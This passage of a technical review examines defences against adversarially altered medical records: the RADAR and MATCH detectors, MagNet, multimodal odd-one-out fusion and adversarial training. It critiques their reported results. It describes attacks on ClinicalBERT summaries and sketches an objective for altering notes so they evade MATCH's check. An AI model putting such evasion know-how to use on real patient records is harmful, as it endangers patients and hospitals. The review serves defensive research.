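The first check is the reconstruction error, in the L1 or L-infinity norm. The second is the Jensen-Shannon divergence, which measures how far apart two probability distributions are. If P holds the classifier's probabilities for x and Q those for x̂, then

JSD(P‖Q) = ½ KL(P‖M) + ½ KL(Q‖M)

where M = ½(P + Q) and KL(P‖M) = Σ Pᵢ log(Pᵢ/Mᵢ). It is zero when P and Q are the same. The RADAR paper applies the formula to the classifier's logits, but it only makes sense for probabilities, which MagNet uses.

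The third check is new in RADAR. It measures how uncertain the classifier is about the reconstruction, using the entropy

H(Q) = −Σ Qᵢ log Qᵢ

With two classes and natural logarithms, H runs from 0, when the classifier is certain, to 0.69, when it gives each class a probability of one half. Wang and colleagues expected altered records to score high because the attack pushes the prediction one way and the reconstruction pulls it back. Three invented patients show how the last two checks behave:

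| Record | Risk of death, submitted | Risk of death, reconstructed | Divergence | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean, clear case | 0.90 | 0.85 | 0.003 | 0.42 |
| Altered | 0.30 | 0.55 | 0.032 | 0.69 |
| Clean, borderline case | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.0005 | 0.69 |

The divergence separates the altered record from both clean ones, but the entropy does not because it depends only on the reconstruction, not on the record the hospital submitted. In a two-class task, an entropy threshold flags risks in a band around one half. A threshold of 0.60 flags every record whose reconstruction has a risk between about 0.29 and 0.71, including those of patients whose risk really is in that range.

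### What the experiment found

Wang and colleagues used the 33,521 intensive-care stays from MIMIC-III that Sun and colleagues had prepared. The target was their mortality LSTM, which had an accuracy of 89.4 percent and an AUC of 0.812. They tested RADAR on records altered under five limits on the size of the change, from 0.5 to 1.5, and chose thresholds that let 95 percent of clean records pass.

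RADAR reportedly detected more than 90 percent of the altered records. Detection improved as the changes grew, though the rates for each size of change appear only in graphs. Entropy contributed by far the most, and RADAR did much better than MagNet's two checks alone.

A rough calculation suggests why reconstruction error helped less. If the autoencoder is off by 0.02 per entry on a typical clean record, the L1 error over 912 entries is about 18. In a separate test, the attack that needed the smallest changes altered a record by a total of 0.52 on average to change its prediction. That could raise the error by at most 3 percent, which ordinary differences between patients could easily hide.

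An attacker has no reason to change a record more than necessary. RADAR was worst at detecting the smallest changes tested, which were the closest to what an attacker needs if the limits refer to the L1 norm. That seems likely because no rescaled entry can move by more than 1.

The data preparation may also have made detection easier. If a patient has only one creatinine reading, filling the gaps makes the whole column flat, and an attack on the finished table can put a single spike in it, which a recurrent autoencoder should reproduce poorly. Changing the real reading before the gaps are filled would shift the whole column and leave no spike.

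### Accuracy gains and false alarms

The paper gives different figures for how much RADAR improves the classifier on altered records. The abstract claims gains of more than 90 percent in accuracy and 60 percent in F1, while the conclusion gives "almost 90%" for accuracy. According to the results section, the reformer adds more than 10 percent on both measures, and the detector adds a further 60 percent or more in accuracy, and 40 percent in F1 for the larger changes. It is unclear whether these are percentage points or relative gains.

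A second inconsistency concerns how RADAR handles flagged records. As described, the method gives the classifier the reconstruction as a repaired input. In the experiment, RADAR instead reversed the prediction, changing death to survival and vice versa.

With this reversal, detecting altered records directly raises accuracy. Suppose an attack has fooled the model on 1,000 records that it originally classified correctly, so its accuracy on them is zero. If RADAR flags and reverses 900 of them, those become correct and accuracy rises to 90 percent. The gain in accuracy here is the same as the detection rate, so it isn't a separate result.

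This correction works only because there are two classes. With ten possible diagnoses, ruling out the predicted one would leave nine others. Guessing among them would correct about 100 of the 900 flagged records, for an accuracy of 10 percent.

Reversal also creates a new way to cause errors. Someone could alter a record enough to set off a check without changing the model's prediction. If that prediction was right, RADAR would make it wrong. The experiment didn't test this because all its attacks aimed to change the prediction.

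The false alarm rate on clean records depends on what the 95 percent refers to. The method section describes thresholds that let 95 percent of clean records pass each check. With three checks, the overall false alarm rate could range from 5 percent, if all three flag the same records, to 15 percent, if they never flag the same one. Independent checks would give 1 − 0.95³, or about 14 percent.

Even so, Wang and colleagues found that RADAR left accuracy on clean records unchanged or slightly improved it. They suggest that the checks tend to flag patients the model had already misclassified, so reversing the prediction corrects it. Accuracy rises only if more than half of the flagged clean records are errors. The model misclassifies 10.6 percent of patients, so at a false alarm rate of 5 percent, the flagged records would have to include about a quarter of its errors, which is plausible for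 a check that picks out borderline cases. At 15 percent, they would have to include over 70 percent.

Always predicting survival is more accurate than the model, so a small rise in accuracy would not mean that the predictions had become more useful. Changing mostly death predictions to survival could raise accuracy while the model missed more of the patients who died.

### Telling tampering from illness

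A record can be hard to reconstruct because the patient is unusual. *Discrepancy-Aware Contrastive Adaptation in Medical Time Series Analysis* (2025) uses this for diagnosis. It trains a model on healthy people and treats a high reconstruction error as evidence of disease, whereas RADAR treats it as evidence of an attack.

RADAR's autoencoder trains on sick patients as well, so the problem should be less severe, but nine in ten of its patients survived. The autoencoder may therefore reconstruct the records of dying patients less accurately and flag them more often. If the model had correctly predicted death for one of these flagged patients, reversing the prediction would wrongly change it to survival. Separate false alarm rates for patients who died and patients who survived would show whether this happens, which an overall rate cannot do.

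In *ROAST*, Elnawawy, Mitra and colleagues (2026) measured how much patients differ. On average, 6.3 percent of a patient's readings in their MIMIC data were statistical outliers, but the figure was 23 percent for the most unusual patients. Such outliers may be genuine readings. *ROAST* argues that a detector trained on all patients therefore learns too broad a range of what is normal, which makes altered records easier to miss.

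As a remedy, ROAST simulates attacks, groups patients by how strongly the attacks affect the model's predictions, and trains the detector only on the less affected group. It also adds altered records from that group, because training on clean records from so few patients would make the detector treat too narrow a range of records as normal. Across three health datasets, the detectors' recall rose by an average of 16.2 percent for black-box attacks and 3.9 percent for white-box attacks.

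These averages come mainly from detectors that don't work like RADAR. The study also includes an LSTM autoencoder that scores records by reconstruction error, but only in additional tests. The study's attacker does not know that a detector exists.

### The enhanced attack

Wang and colleagues did try to make their attack harder to detect. They started from an attack like Sun and colleagues', which balances changing the prediction against the size of the alteration, and added a term meant to keep altered records close to the distribution of clean ones. The new attack minimises

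L_y + α‖x′ − x‖ₚ − β N(x | x′, I)

Here x is now the clean record and x′ the altered one, L_y measures how far the original prediction is still ahead, and α and β are weights. The last term is the density at x of a normal distribution centred on x′. I is the identity matrix, which means that every entry has a variance of 1 and that the entries are independent. Written out for d entries, the density is

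N(x | x′, I) = (2π)^(−d/2) · exp(−½‖x − x′‖₂²)

The first factor is constant, and the second depends only on the Euclidean distance between the two records, so increasing the density means reducing that distance. The formula does not include other patients' records or the relations between measurements or between hours.

Suppose one attack raises a patient's heart rate by 0.05 in each of four consecutive hours, and another alternates between raising and lowering it by 0.05 each hour for four hours. The distance is 0.10 in both cases, so the Gaussian term is identical, but only the second record has a zigzag.

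The density also causes a numerical problem. With 912 entries, its constant factor is about 10⁻³⁶⁴, which standard computer arithmetic rounds to zero. A working program would have to drop the constant or use the logarithm of the density. The logarithm gives an ordinary penalty on the squared L2 distance.

The measurements fit this reading. The table gives averages for records whose prediction changed, and the last column measures how far the altered records as a group differ from the clean ones:

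| Attack | L1 | L-infinity | KL divergence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit on size | 3.672 | 0.427 | 6.521 |
| L1 | 0.815 | 0.138 | 0.736 |
| L1, enhanced | 0.524 | 0.129 | 0.811 |
| L-infinity | 0.920 | 0.131 | 0.817 |
| L-infinity, enhanced | 0.792 | 0.119 | 0.735 |

The enhanced attacks made smaller changes in both norms. But the L1 version moved the altered records further from the clean distribution, from 0.736 to 0.811, although the new term was meant to bring them closer. Only the L-infinity version improved on that measure. Since the new term adds to the total penalty on distance, a larger α might have reduced the changes just as well.

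Both enhanced attacks succeeded more often than the originals, and RADAR detected them less often. They are useful for testing smaller alterations, but they are not adaptive attacks on RADAR because their formula includes neither the autoencoder nor the classifier's confidence in the reconstruction. They are therefore not designed to evade the entropy check, which accounts for most of RADAR's detections.

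The choice of attack may even have helped that check. Like Sun and colleagues' attack, the attack usually gains nothing by changing the record further once the prediction has changed, so it tends to stop just past that point, where the classifier is least certain. The reconstruction is then likely to fall in the uncertain band too.

### Attackers who know about the detector

MagNet performs poorly against adaptive attacks. Carlini and Wagner (2017), in *MagNet and "Efficient Defenses Against Adversarial Attacks" are Not Robust*, tested it in the setting where Meng and Chen had reported accuracy of about 80 percent, with an attacker who knows the design but not the autoencoders' weights. Their attack succeeded on 99 percent of MNIST images and all CIFAR-10 images. It needed larger changes than it did without the defence, with the average L2 change rising from 1.64 to 2.25 on MNIST and from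 0.30 to 0.45 on CIFAR-10.

They also succeeded in every case against APE-GAN, a similar defence that repairs images with a different kind of network. The repair moved the altered images further from the originals, raising the average distance from 4.3 to 5.8. This is a warning for any defence that treats a reconstruction as a corrected input.

Some attackers could evade MagNet without knowing about it. *On The Utility of Conditional Generation Based Mutual Information* (2018) reports that MagNet was less effective against changes kept small in the L1 norm. The attacks on hourly records often use the same norm.

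These results do not prove that RADAR would fail in the same way, since it has a different network and an extra check, and it works on records rather than images. But its main test has the weakness they exposed, because the attacker did not design the changes to pass the checks. Wang's (2022) doctoral dissertation, *Towards the Robustness of Deep Learning Systems Against Adversarial Examples*, presents the RADAR experiments again with the same figures and no adaptive attack. In a later chapter, Wang motivates certified defences by noting that a stronger attack can easily break a defence supported only by experiments.

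### Detection and classification

Tramèr (2021) proved in *Detecting Adversarial Examples Is (Nearly) As Hard As Classifying Them* that a detector robust to changes up to a distance ε can be turned into a classifier robust up to ε/2, with at least the same robust accuracy. This limits how much easier it can be to detect an altered input than to classify it correctly, even though a detector doesn't have to work out the right answer.

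In this result, a classifier with a detector is robust on a record if it accepts the clean version and classifies it correctly, and if it either flags or correctly classifies every altered version within ε. Take ε = 0.2 and suppose someone has altered a record by at most 0.1. The new classifier works like this:

1. If the detector accepts the altered record, use the label that comes with it.
2. If the detector flags it, search all records within 0.1 of it for one that the detector accepts, and use that label.

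The search always finds a record, because the clean record is within 0.1 of the altered one and the detector accepts it. Any record the search finds is at most 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2 from the clean one. Within that distance, the detector accepts only records with the right label, so the answer is correct.

The proof can be used to check published claims about detectors, though it doesn't provide a practical classifier because a neural network can't feasibly search every nearby record. The construction needs no extra training data, and Tramèr argues that a lack of data seems to limit robust classifiers more than a lack of computing power does. Claims about a detector are therefore suspect if they imply a classifier far better than any known one.

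Tramèr applied the check to 14 published image detectors, which did not include MagNet. The results claimed for twelve of them implied classifiers far more robust than the best available. One paper claimed 75 percent robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 for L2 changes up to 2.9, while the best classifier had 30 percent at half that distance. Most of the 14 papers had not used adaptive attacks, and later work broke several of the defences.

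When a paper reports only error rates, Tramèr uses the bound

robust accuracy ≥ 1 − false alarm rate − missed attacks − error on clean data

With false alarms of 5 to 15 percent, missed attacks of 10 percent and a clean error of 10.6 percent for RADAR, the bound gives an accuracy under attack of 64 to 74 percent, if the tested attacks were the strongest possible. That could be remarkable for images, but it is not for these records, because a model that predicts survival for everyone is right for 90.5 percent of patients however much their records are altered. Tramèr's check is of little use on such unbalanced data unless the rates are broken down by outcome.

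### Attacks on explanations

Some medical models also explain their predictions. RETAIN, the recurrent network in several of the attacks on diagnosis codes, scores how much each measurement at each hour contributed to the result. Razmi, Lou and colleagues (2023), in *Interpretation Attacks and Defenses on Predictive Models using Electronic Health Records*, altered records so that the prediction stayed the same but the scores changed. A clinician would see the right prediction with misleading scores, such as scores resembling those for a patient with a different outcome.

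The experiment used the same MIMIC-III stays as Wang and colleagues, with RETAIN as the target model. RADAR detected every conventional adversarial example but far fewer of the attacks on explanations. The paper shows the exact rates only in a graph and doesn't report a false alarm rate with the 100 percent detection rate.

Two of RADAR's three checks use the classifier's output to detect signs that someone has pushed a prediction across the boundary. An attack that doesn't change the prediction may produce no such signs. The changes were also confined to a few entries, mostly in the last hours, so they added little to the reconstruction error. Razmi and colleagues had designed two attack variants to keep the model's output close to normal, partly to avoid detection. The variant that kept the model confident was generally the hardest to detect from the model's output, which supports the suspicion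 that RADAR's entropy check works better when attacks stop near the boundary.

Razmi and colleagues used an autoencoder with RADAR's architecture to clean the records rather than flag altered ones. The model's explanation is then based on the reconstruction instead of the submitted record. They expected this to work because the alterations are isolated and fairly large, so an autoencoder can smooth them out using the surrounding hours. It can remove a change that is large within its own cell even if the change is too small to stand out in the total reconstruction error.

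On 100 records, the autoencoder did better on all three metrics than SmoothGrad, which adds random noise to a record many times and averages the resulting explanations. The first metric was whether the most important entries, and the direction of their effect, matched the original explanation or the attacker's target. The second made the same comparison hour by hour, and the third compared how each measurement's scores changed over time.

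The paper tests the denoiser on one variant of the attack and describes no attack designed to get past it. MagNet's reformer also used reconstruction to remove alterations, and it looked effective until it was tested against such an attack.

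## Checking clinical notes against measurements

RADAR looks for signs of tampering within the table of measurements. A patient's chart usually also contains a discharge summary, which a doctor writes at the end of a hospital stay and which should describe the same illness as the measurements. If someone alters only the summary, the two may no longer agree. Wang, Park and colleagues (2020) used this idea to build a detector called MATCH, described in *Utilizing Multimodal Feature Consistency to Detect Adversarial Examples on Clinical Summaries*. Three of them also worked on RADAR.

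MATCH assumes that the attacker can reach one kind of patient data, or modality, and that another is intact. Wang, Park and colleagues chose the summary as the modality at risk because outside dictation companies often produce it.

### How MATCH compares a note with a table

The task is to predict whether a patient will return to hospital within 30 days. Two models make this prediction separately, one from the summary and one from the measurements, and MATCH compares their internal features:

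1. ClinicalBERT reads the summary and produces a vector. Huang, Altosaar and Ranganath (2019), in *ClinicalBERT*, created this model by training BERT further on MIMIC-III notes and then on readmission.
2. A second network reads 90 vital signs and laboratory tests over the 120 hours before discharge, or 10,800 numbers. It has several two-way LSTM layers, a convolutional layer, which slides small filters along the sequence to pick up local patterns, and a final layer that produces another vector.
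3. A small network for each modality, the projector, maps that modality's vector into a shared space.
4. MATCH measures the distance between the two projected vectors and flags the patient if

‖p₁(F₁(m₁)) − p₂(F₂(m₂))‖₂ > δ

Here m₁ is the summary, m₂ is the table, F₁ and F₂ are the two models up to the layer before their output, and p₁ and p₂ are the projectors. All training uses clean records. The defender sets δ by deciding what share of clean records should pass.

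MATCH compares feature vectors, so it doesn't check whether a creatinine value in the summary agrees with the laboratory result. The vectors come from models trained to predict readmission and mostly contain whatever helps with that prediction. *Using multimodal model consistency to detect adversarial attacks* (Molloy, Park and colleagues, 2021), IBM's patent application for the method, gives an example in which an attacker changes "today" to "tonight" and the prediction changes. No blood test result could show that this edit is false. MATCH can catch it only because a change that reverses the prediction also moves ClinicalBERT's features, perhaps far enough from those of the measurements to cross the threshold.

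### What keeps the projections from collapsing

The projectors learn by minimising the mean squared difference between the two projected vectors:

min over θ₁, θ₂ of MSE(p₁(F₁(m₁)) − p₂(F₂(m₂)))

where θ₁ and θ₂ are the projectors' weights. The easiest way to make this zero is to ignore the patient. If both projectors output the same constant for everyone, the loss is perfect and the distance is zero for every record, altered or not.

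Suppose each vector is a single number and each projector multiplies it by the same weight. Patient A has 1.0 from the note and 0.8 from the measurements, and patient B has −1.0 and −0.9. An attack then changes A's note from 1.0 to −1.0:

| Weight | Distance, A | Distance, B | Distance, A altered | Training loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 1.8 | 0.025 |
| 0.1 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.18 | 0.00025 |
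| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Shrinking the weight doesn't by itself harm detection, because the threshold shrinks with it and the altered note still stands out by the same factor. But if the weight reaches zero, detection becomes impossible, even though the training loss is then at its lowest.

Neither the MATCH paper nor the patent application describes anything in the objective to prevent the projectors from collapsing. MATCH did detect attacks, so its projectors cannot have collapsed completely. Training may have stopped early enough, or the code may contain a constraint that the descriptions leave out. Someone who rebuilt the system and trained it for longer could end up with a lower loss and a worse detector. In a partial collapse, which would be harder to notice, the projectors might keep a few features and drop the rest. An alteration that affected only the dropped features would then leave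 the distance unchanged.

A contrastive loss is one remedy. Liang, Pan and Xiong (2025), in *Causal Representation Learning from Multimodal Clinical Records under Non-Random Modality Missingness*, used one in a model that reconstructs a missing modality from the others. Let e_i be the vector for one of patient i's modalities and ê_i its reconstruction. The loss is

−log [ exp(sim(e_i, ê_i)/τ) / Σ_j exp(sim(e_i, ê_j)/τ) ]

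where sim is the cosine similarity, j runs over the patients in the comparison, and τ controls how sharply the loss separates them. Each vector has to be closer to its own reconstruction than to anyone else's. If every reconstruction were the same, the fraction would be 1/n for n patients and the loss would be log n, or 4.6 for 100 patients, no better than guessing. Applied to MATCH, the same loss would require each summary to lie closer to its own patient's measurements than to other patients'.

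### Attacks on ClinicalBERT

The experiment used summaries that Huang and colleagues had prepared from MIMIC-III, covering 34,560 patients. ClinicalBERT had an AUC of 0.768, and the model for the measurements had one of 0.65.

Wang, Park and colleagues attacked the summaries with Text-FGM, which replaces words by following the gradient, and DeepWordBug, which misspells them. They adapted Text-FGM to change one word at a time, starting with the most important, and allowed changes to 4, 8 or 16 percent of the words. At 8 percent, or 24 words in a 300-word passage, Text-FGM succeeded nearly 80 percent of the time. They considered the altered texts indistinguishable from the originals to people, but they supported this with a few examples and did not test it with readers.

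How ClinicalBERT handles long notes may also help an attacker. The model accepts at most 512 word fragments at once, so Huang and colleagues split the text into n pieces and combined the predicted risks as

P = (P_max + P_mean · n/c) / (1 + n/c)

with c = 2. P_max is the highest risk for any piece and P_mean the average. Suppose a summary has five pieces with a risk of 0.20 each, so that P is 0.20. If an attacker raises one piece to 0.90, the average becomes 0.34 and P rises to (0.90 + 0.34 × 2.5) / 3.5 = 0.50. Lowering a high risk takes more work, because every high-scoring piece has to change. The MATCH paper doesn't explain whether its attacks targeted whole summaries or single pieces.

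The AUC of 0.768 may be too high. According to the code repository, onefact's *ClinicalBERT*, the developers later updated their results with "the correct pretraining test splitting method". This suggests that the original model's pretraining data included some of the test notes.

The data may also have included patients who died in hospital, whom Huang and colleagues meant to exclude. The MATCH paper and the first version of Huang and colleagues' paper both give 2,963 admissions followed by readmission and 48,150 without. The total, 51,113, is exactly what remains of MIMIC-III's 58,976 admissions after removing only the 7,863 newborns. Huang and colleagues' later version has only 42,358 admissions without readmission. The earlier figure may be just a reporting error. If the deaths were still in the data, a model could have improved its score by recognising summaries of patients who had died,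 since none of them could be readmitted.

### Detection with and without the spelling filter

The main detection results, with 16 percent of the words changed, were:

| Attack | Detector | Detection rate | False alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text-FGM | MATCH | over 60% | 20% |
| DeepWordBug | MATCH | over 60% | 30% |
| DeepWordBug | Spelling filter, then MATCH | close to 100% | close to 0% |

MATCH does better than chance, since a detector that flagged notes at random would catch 20 percent of the attacks at a 20 percent false alarm rate. Detection was worse when the attacker changed fewer words.

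The near-perfect result in the last row comes mostly from the filter rather than MATCH. The filter flags notes with too many misspelled words, and DeepWordBug adds enough misspellings to stand out even in clinical notes. Because either detector can raise an alarm, the combination has at least as many false alarms as each one alone. A combined false-alarm rate close to zero therefore requires a threshold at which MATCH flags almost no clean notes, and MATCH is unlikely to catch many attacks at that threshold. The filter is of little use against Text-FGM, whose replacements are spelled correctly.

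Even the results for MATCH alone don't show how much the measurements contribute. Replacing 16 percent of the words with their nearest neighbours in vector space can produce strange text, which may have unusual features. The distance could then be large whatever the measurements were. The paper doesn't include a simple test of this, which would be to pair each altered summary with another patient's measurements. If MATCH detected the attacks equally well, it would be detecting strange text rather than a mismatch between the text and the measurements.

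### Accuracy after reversing flagged predictions

Wang, Park and colleagues also compared MATCH with adversarial training, in which the classifier learns from altered examples. To get an accuracy for MATCH, they reversed the prediction for every flagged patient, as in the RADAR experiment. Without a defence, accuracy on clean summaries was 0.672. Under Text-FGM it was:

| Words changed | No defence | Adversarial training | MATCH |
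|---|---|---|---|
| 4% | 0.483 | 0.471 | 0.522 |
| 8% | 0.450 | 0.464 | 0.523 |
| 16% | 0.407 | 0.435 | 0.525 |

How good these figures are depends on the balance of the classes in the test set, which was probably close to even. Only 5.8 percent of the 51,113 admissions led to readmission, so on the full data a model that always predicted no readmission would score 0.942, and all the figures above would be very poor. But Huang and colleagues dropped negative cases to balance the classes, and their results fit a balanced test set. They report an area under the precision-recall curve of 0.747. Random ranking scores the share of positives on this measure, which is 0.058 on the full data and 0.5 on balanced data. Even their simplest model, which only counts words, scored 0.674 with an AUC of 0.684, a combination that would be very unlikely if only 5.8 percent of cases were positive. Wang, Park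 and colleagues used the same prepared data but do not give the balance of their test set.

MATCH's 0.525 is barely better than the 0.5 that a coin toss would score if the classes were balanced. In a two-class task, reversing every prediction turns an accuracy of a into 1 − a. Reversing the undefended model's predictions, with no detector, would score 0.593 with 16 percent of the words changed and 0.550 with 8 percent, both higher than MATCH's score. With 4 percent changed, it would score 0.517, slightly below MATCH.

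The result at 16 percent is also about what random flagging would give. If every test note was altered and MATCH flagged 63 percent of them regardless of whether the prediction was wrong, accuracy would be 0.37 × 0.407 + 0.63 × 0.593 = 0.524. The improvement over no defence could therefore come entirely from reversing predictions in a group where most were wrong.

The accuracy in the table does not match the reported attack success. If Text-FGM had reversed 80 percent of the correct predictions, accuracy with 8 percent of the words changed should have fallen to about 0.13, not 0.450. Even if the attack had also corrected 80 percent of the wrong predictions, accuracy would have been only 0.40. The test may have mixed clean and altered notes, or the researchers may have defined success differently.

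The comparison also leaves out MATCH's effect on clean notes. At a false alarm rate of 20 percent, reversing flagged predictions would lower clean accuracy from 0.672 to 0.8 × 0.672 + 0.2 × 0.328 = 0.603, assuming flags are unrelated to whether a prediction is right. Expected accuracy would fall by 0.069 on clean notes and rise by 0.118 on altered notes, if the table covers only altered notes. Reversal would then raise overall accuracy only if attackers had altered more than a third of all notes.

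An even simpler alternative is to ignore the notes and use the model that takes only measurements, which no change to a summary can affect. If its scores in each class follow normal distributions with equal spread, its AUC of 0.65 corresponds to an accuracy of about 0.61 on balanced data. The same conversion gives 0.70 for ClinicalBERT, slightly above the reported 0.672, so 0.61 may be slightly too high. It would still be well above MATCH's accuracy of 0.525 under attack and about equal to the estimate of 0.603 for MATCH on clean notes.

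Unlike the system in the experiment, the one in Molloy and colleagues' patent application discards the suspicious note instead of reversing the prediction. This avoids turning correct predictions into wrong ones, but the hospital then needs another way to assess the patient.

### False alarms when attacks are rare

Suppose someone has altered one note in every 1,000. With 60 percent detection and 20 percent false alarms, MATCH would raise on average 0.6 true alarms and 199.8 false ones per 1,000 notes, or about 333 false alarms for each true one. In general,

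false alarms per true alarm = f(1 − q) / (dq)

where q is the share of altered notes, d the detection rate and f the false alarm rate. For the same detector:

| Share of notes altered | True alarms per 1,000 notes | False alarms per 1,000 notes | False alarms per true alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.6 | 199.8 | 333 |
| 1 in 100 | 6 | 198 | 33 |
| 1 in 10 | 60 | 180 | 3 |
| 1 in 4 | 150 | 150 | 1 |

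Staff would have to review about a fifth of all summaries even if nobody attacked the hospital. Because of concern about alarm fatigue, the tendency of staff to ignore alarms that are usually false, Huang and colleagues measured how many readmissions their model could find when 80 percent of its alerts were correct. If one note in 1,000 were altered and MATCH's detection rate stayed the same, it could raise only three false alarms per 20,000 clean notes and still meet that standard.

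Reviewing a flag isn't easy either. A distance between two vectors doesn't show the reviewer which sentence to check or which measurement contradicts it.

### How much notes and measurements overlap

MATCH needs the two modalities to contain some of the same information. A discharge summary describes the patient's history, treatment and condition on leaving, while the table contains 90 measurements from at most the last five days. For shorter stays, Wang, Park and colleagues filled the remaining rows by repeating the last one, so a two-day stay has 72 hours of padding. A summary might mention an old diagnosis, a missed appointment or the fact that the patient lives alone. Any of these could affect the risk of readmission, but none can be checked against a blood pressure reading.

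Notes and measurements can also disagree when nobody has altered either. A patient with a history of high blood pressure may have normal readings because the drugs work. A summary may report a low sodium level from the day of admission that doctors corrected before the five-day window began. Doctors also copy outdated passages from earlier notes. Flagging such a passage might help correct the chart, but it would still count as a false alarm in a test of attack detection.

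MATCH compares features learned for predicting readmission, so how well each model predicts also matters. Wang, Park and colleagues argue that the lower AUC for measurements does no harm, because the model only has to learn useful features and the two models perform comparably. A rough calculation suggests that it could matter a lot. Suppose a detector simply flagged patients for whom the two models gave different answers, and the note model was right for 67 percent of patients and the measurement model for 60 percent, with unrelated errors. The models would disagree on 0.67 × 0.40 + 0.33 × 0.60 = 47 percent of clean records. If an attack reversed every prediction from the notes, they would disagree on only 53 percent, so the detector would be almost useless.

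MATCH does better than this on Text-FGM, so it must use something beyond the two answers. Its features may contain more detail, the models may tend to make mistakes on the same patients, or the altered notes may look strange.

### Attackers who plan for the check

None of the attacks on MATCH tried to avoid detection. An attacker with access to the whole system could look for an altered summary x′ that minimises

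L_y(x′) + γ · max{0, ‖p₁(F₁(x′)) − p₂(F₂(m₂))‖₂ − δ}

where L_y measures how far the original prediction is still ahead and γ is a weight. The second term is zero as long as the distance stays within the threshold, so the attacker doesn't have to make the note fit the measurements perfectly. It only has to fit about as well as the worst clean notes that pass. An insider who writes the summary can usually see the measurements too, and could calculate this term if they also had the models. Since words can't change gradually, the search is harder than it was for the images that defeated MagNet, but an attack like Text-FGM could include the extra term when ranking replacements.

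For some patients, an attacker would have little need to evade MATCH. If the measurements already suggest the wrong outcome, altering the note to suggest the same outcome may make it agree more closely with the measurements. MATCH might then flag the unaltered summary and accept the altered one. By the estimate above, the measurement model is wrong for about four patients in ten, and an attacker who can choose which notes to alter could select these patients.

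The attacker might also alter both the notes and the measurements. Molloy and colleagues consider this unrealistic. It would be difficult for someone at a dictation company who never handles laboratory data, but much easier for someone who can write to the hospital's database. RADAR is designed for attackers who can change measurements. A hospital could run it on the measurements before using them to check the notes, but it would then get false alarms from both detectors.

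### Combining three or more kinds of data

A detector that compares only two modalities can find a disagreement but can't tell which modality is wrong. MATCH assumes which one it is. If there are three modalities, a detector can instead reject the one that disagrees with the other two.

Yang, Lin and colleagues (2022), in *Defending Multimodal Fusion Models against Single-Source Adversaries*, found that using more modalities does not by itself protect a model from attack. They tested models that combine three inputs to recognise actions in kitchen videos, detect objects on roads, or judge the sentiment of film reviews. Attacking any one input severely reduced the performance of the ordinary models. For kitchen actions, accuracy fell from 30 percent to zero with the other two inputs intact. Averaging the outputs of three separate models also failed, because one extreme output can dominate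 an average.

Their defence adds an odd-one-out network, which compares the features from all k modalities. It gives a probability o_i that modality i is the altered one, and a further probability o_{k+1} that none is. The model also has k + 1 small networks for combining the features. Network e_i leaves out modality i, and e_{k+1} uses everything. The final features are

z_out = Σ oᵢ eᵢ(z), summed from i = 1 to k + 1

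where z holds the features of all the modalities. If the odd-one-out network is 90 percent sure that someone has altered the camera image, the combination that ignores the camera gets 90 percent of the weight.

Unlike MATCH, the system needs adversarial examples during training. Each training step alters each modality to attack the current model, including its defence. The new parts learn to identify the altered modality and still give the right answer. The networks that extract features from each input stay fixed, which saves computing time and helps preserve accuracy on clean data.

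Yang and colleagues tested the result with adaptive white-box attacks. The table shows accuracy for actions and sentiment, and average precision for cars, all in percent. The last column is for a model trained without the attacked input, which is what the defence could hope for if it always identified the altered modality:

| Task and attacked input | Ordinary model, clean | Ordinary model, attacked | Robust model, attacked | Model without that input |
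|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen actions, video frames | 30.2 | 0.0 | 16.8 | 21.9 |
| Cars, camera | 93.5 | 14.3 | 85.1 | 90.4 |
| Sentiment (two classes), text | 79.8 | 39.5 | 66.1 | 69.8 |

This is much stronger evidence than there is for MATCH, because the attacker was trying to get past the defence, but it covers only particular attacks. The attack on images and sound was a ten-step gradient search with a fixed limit on the size of the changes, and the attack on text replaced one word per sentence.

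The defence worked best when the inputs contained much of the same information. On the road data, which combined a camera image with two depth maps, the odd-one-out network identified the altered input at least 93 percent of the time and wrongly flagged clean data 4 percent of the time. On the kitchen videos, where sound, motion and images carry different information, it identified altered images 73 percent of the time and wrongly flagged a third of the clean clips. Notes and measurements probably resemble the kitchen data more than the road data.

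Those false alarms did less damage than they would in MATCH, because they reduced an input's influence on the answer, whereas a false alarm in MATCH's experiment reversed the answer. Accuracy on clean kitchen videos was 31.4 percent, slightly higher than the ordinary model's.

Yang and colleagues studied attacks on one modality at a time. *MMCert* (2024) covers changes to both inputs of a two-modality model and proves how many changes to each cannot alter the result. It classifies many random samples of the elements in each input, such as pixels, and takes the most frequent answer. If an attacker changes only a few elements, most samples will not include them. The experiments covered road images and emotion recognition.

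Neither defence has results on patient records, and a hospital would have to find a suitable third modality. If it used diagnosis codes, an altered summary could lead to matching codes, because coders assign many of them by reading the notes. The summary and codes would then outvote the correct measurements. X-rays are more independent of the notes, but many patients don't have one.

Clinical notes are often missing. Liang and colleagues found that 24.5 percent of patients in MIMIC-IV had no discharge summary. Patients with more kinds of data also had higher rates of readmission and later intensive care, probably because doctors order more tests and write more about sicker patients. A consistency check trained only on complete records would therefore learn mostly from sicker patients and might raise more false alarms for healthier ones.

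Liang and colleagues' model uses the pattern of missing data as an input, which improved its predictions of readmission. They did not study attacks, but an attacker might be able to change the prediction of such a model by withholding a document, without writing anything false. A check that compares two documents would not detect this, because one of them would be missing.

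## Training models to withstand altered inputs

RADAR and MATCH are designed to detect altered records and leave the prediction model unchanged. Another approach is to change the model so that it still gives the right answer on altered inputs. The best-known method is adversarial training, which was a baseline in the MATCH experiment and did little for ClinicalBERT. Results elsewhere range from poor to fairly good and depend heavily on how researchers produce the altered examples.

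### The worst permitted version of each record

Ordinary training adjusts a model's weights θ to reduce its average loss L, a number that grows as the model gives the correct answer a lower probability. Adversarial training computes the loss on the worst permitted version of each record instead:

min over θ of E[ max over x′ in B(x) of L(F_θ(x′), y) ]

Here B(x) is the perturbation set of x, and E is the average over the training records. The inner maximization attacks the current model, and the outer minimization adjusts the weights in response. Training has to alternate between the two because changing the weights usually changes the worst-case perturbation.

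In the toy model from the first section, changing each measurement by 0.02 lowered a patient's score from 1.7 to 1.52, below the threshold of 1.6 for predicting death. The patient did die, and if 0.02 is the limit on each change, 1.52 is the lowest score an attacker can produce. Training could lower the threshold to 1.5, so that the model correctly predicts death for every permitted version of this record. But the model would then also predict death for survivors who score between 1.5 and 1.6 on clean records, so training a model to resist attacks can reduce its accuracy on clean records.

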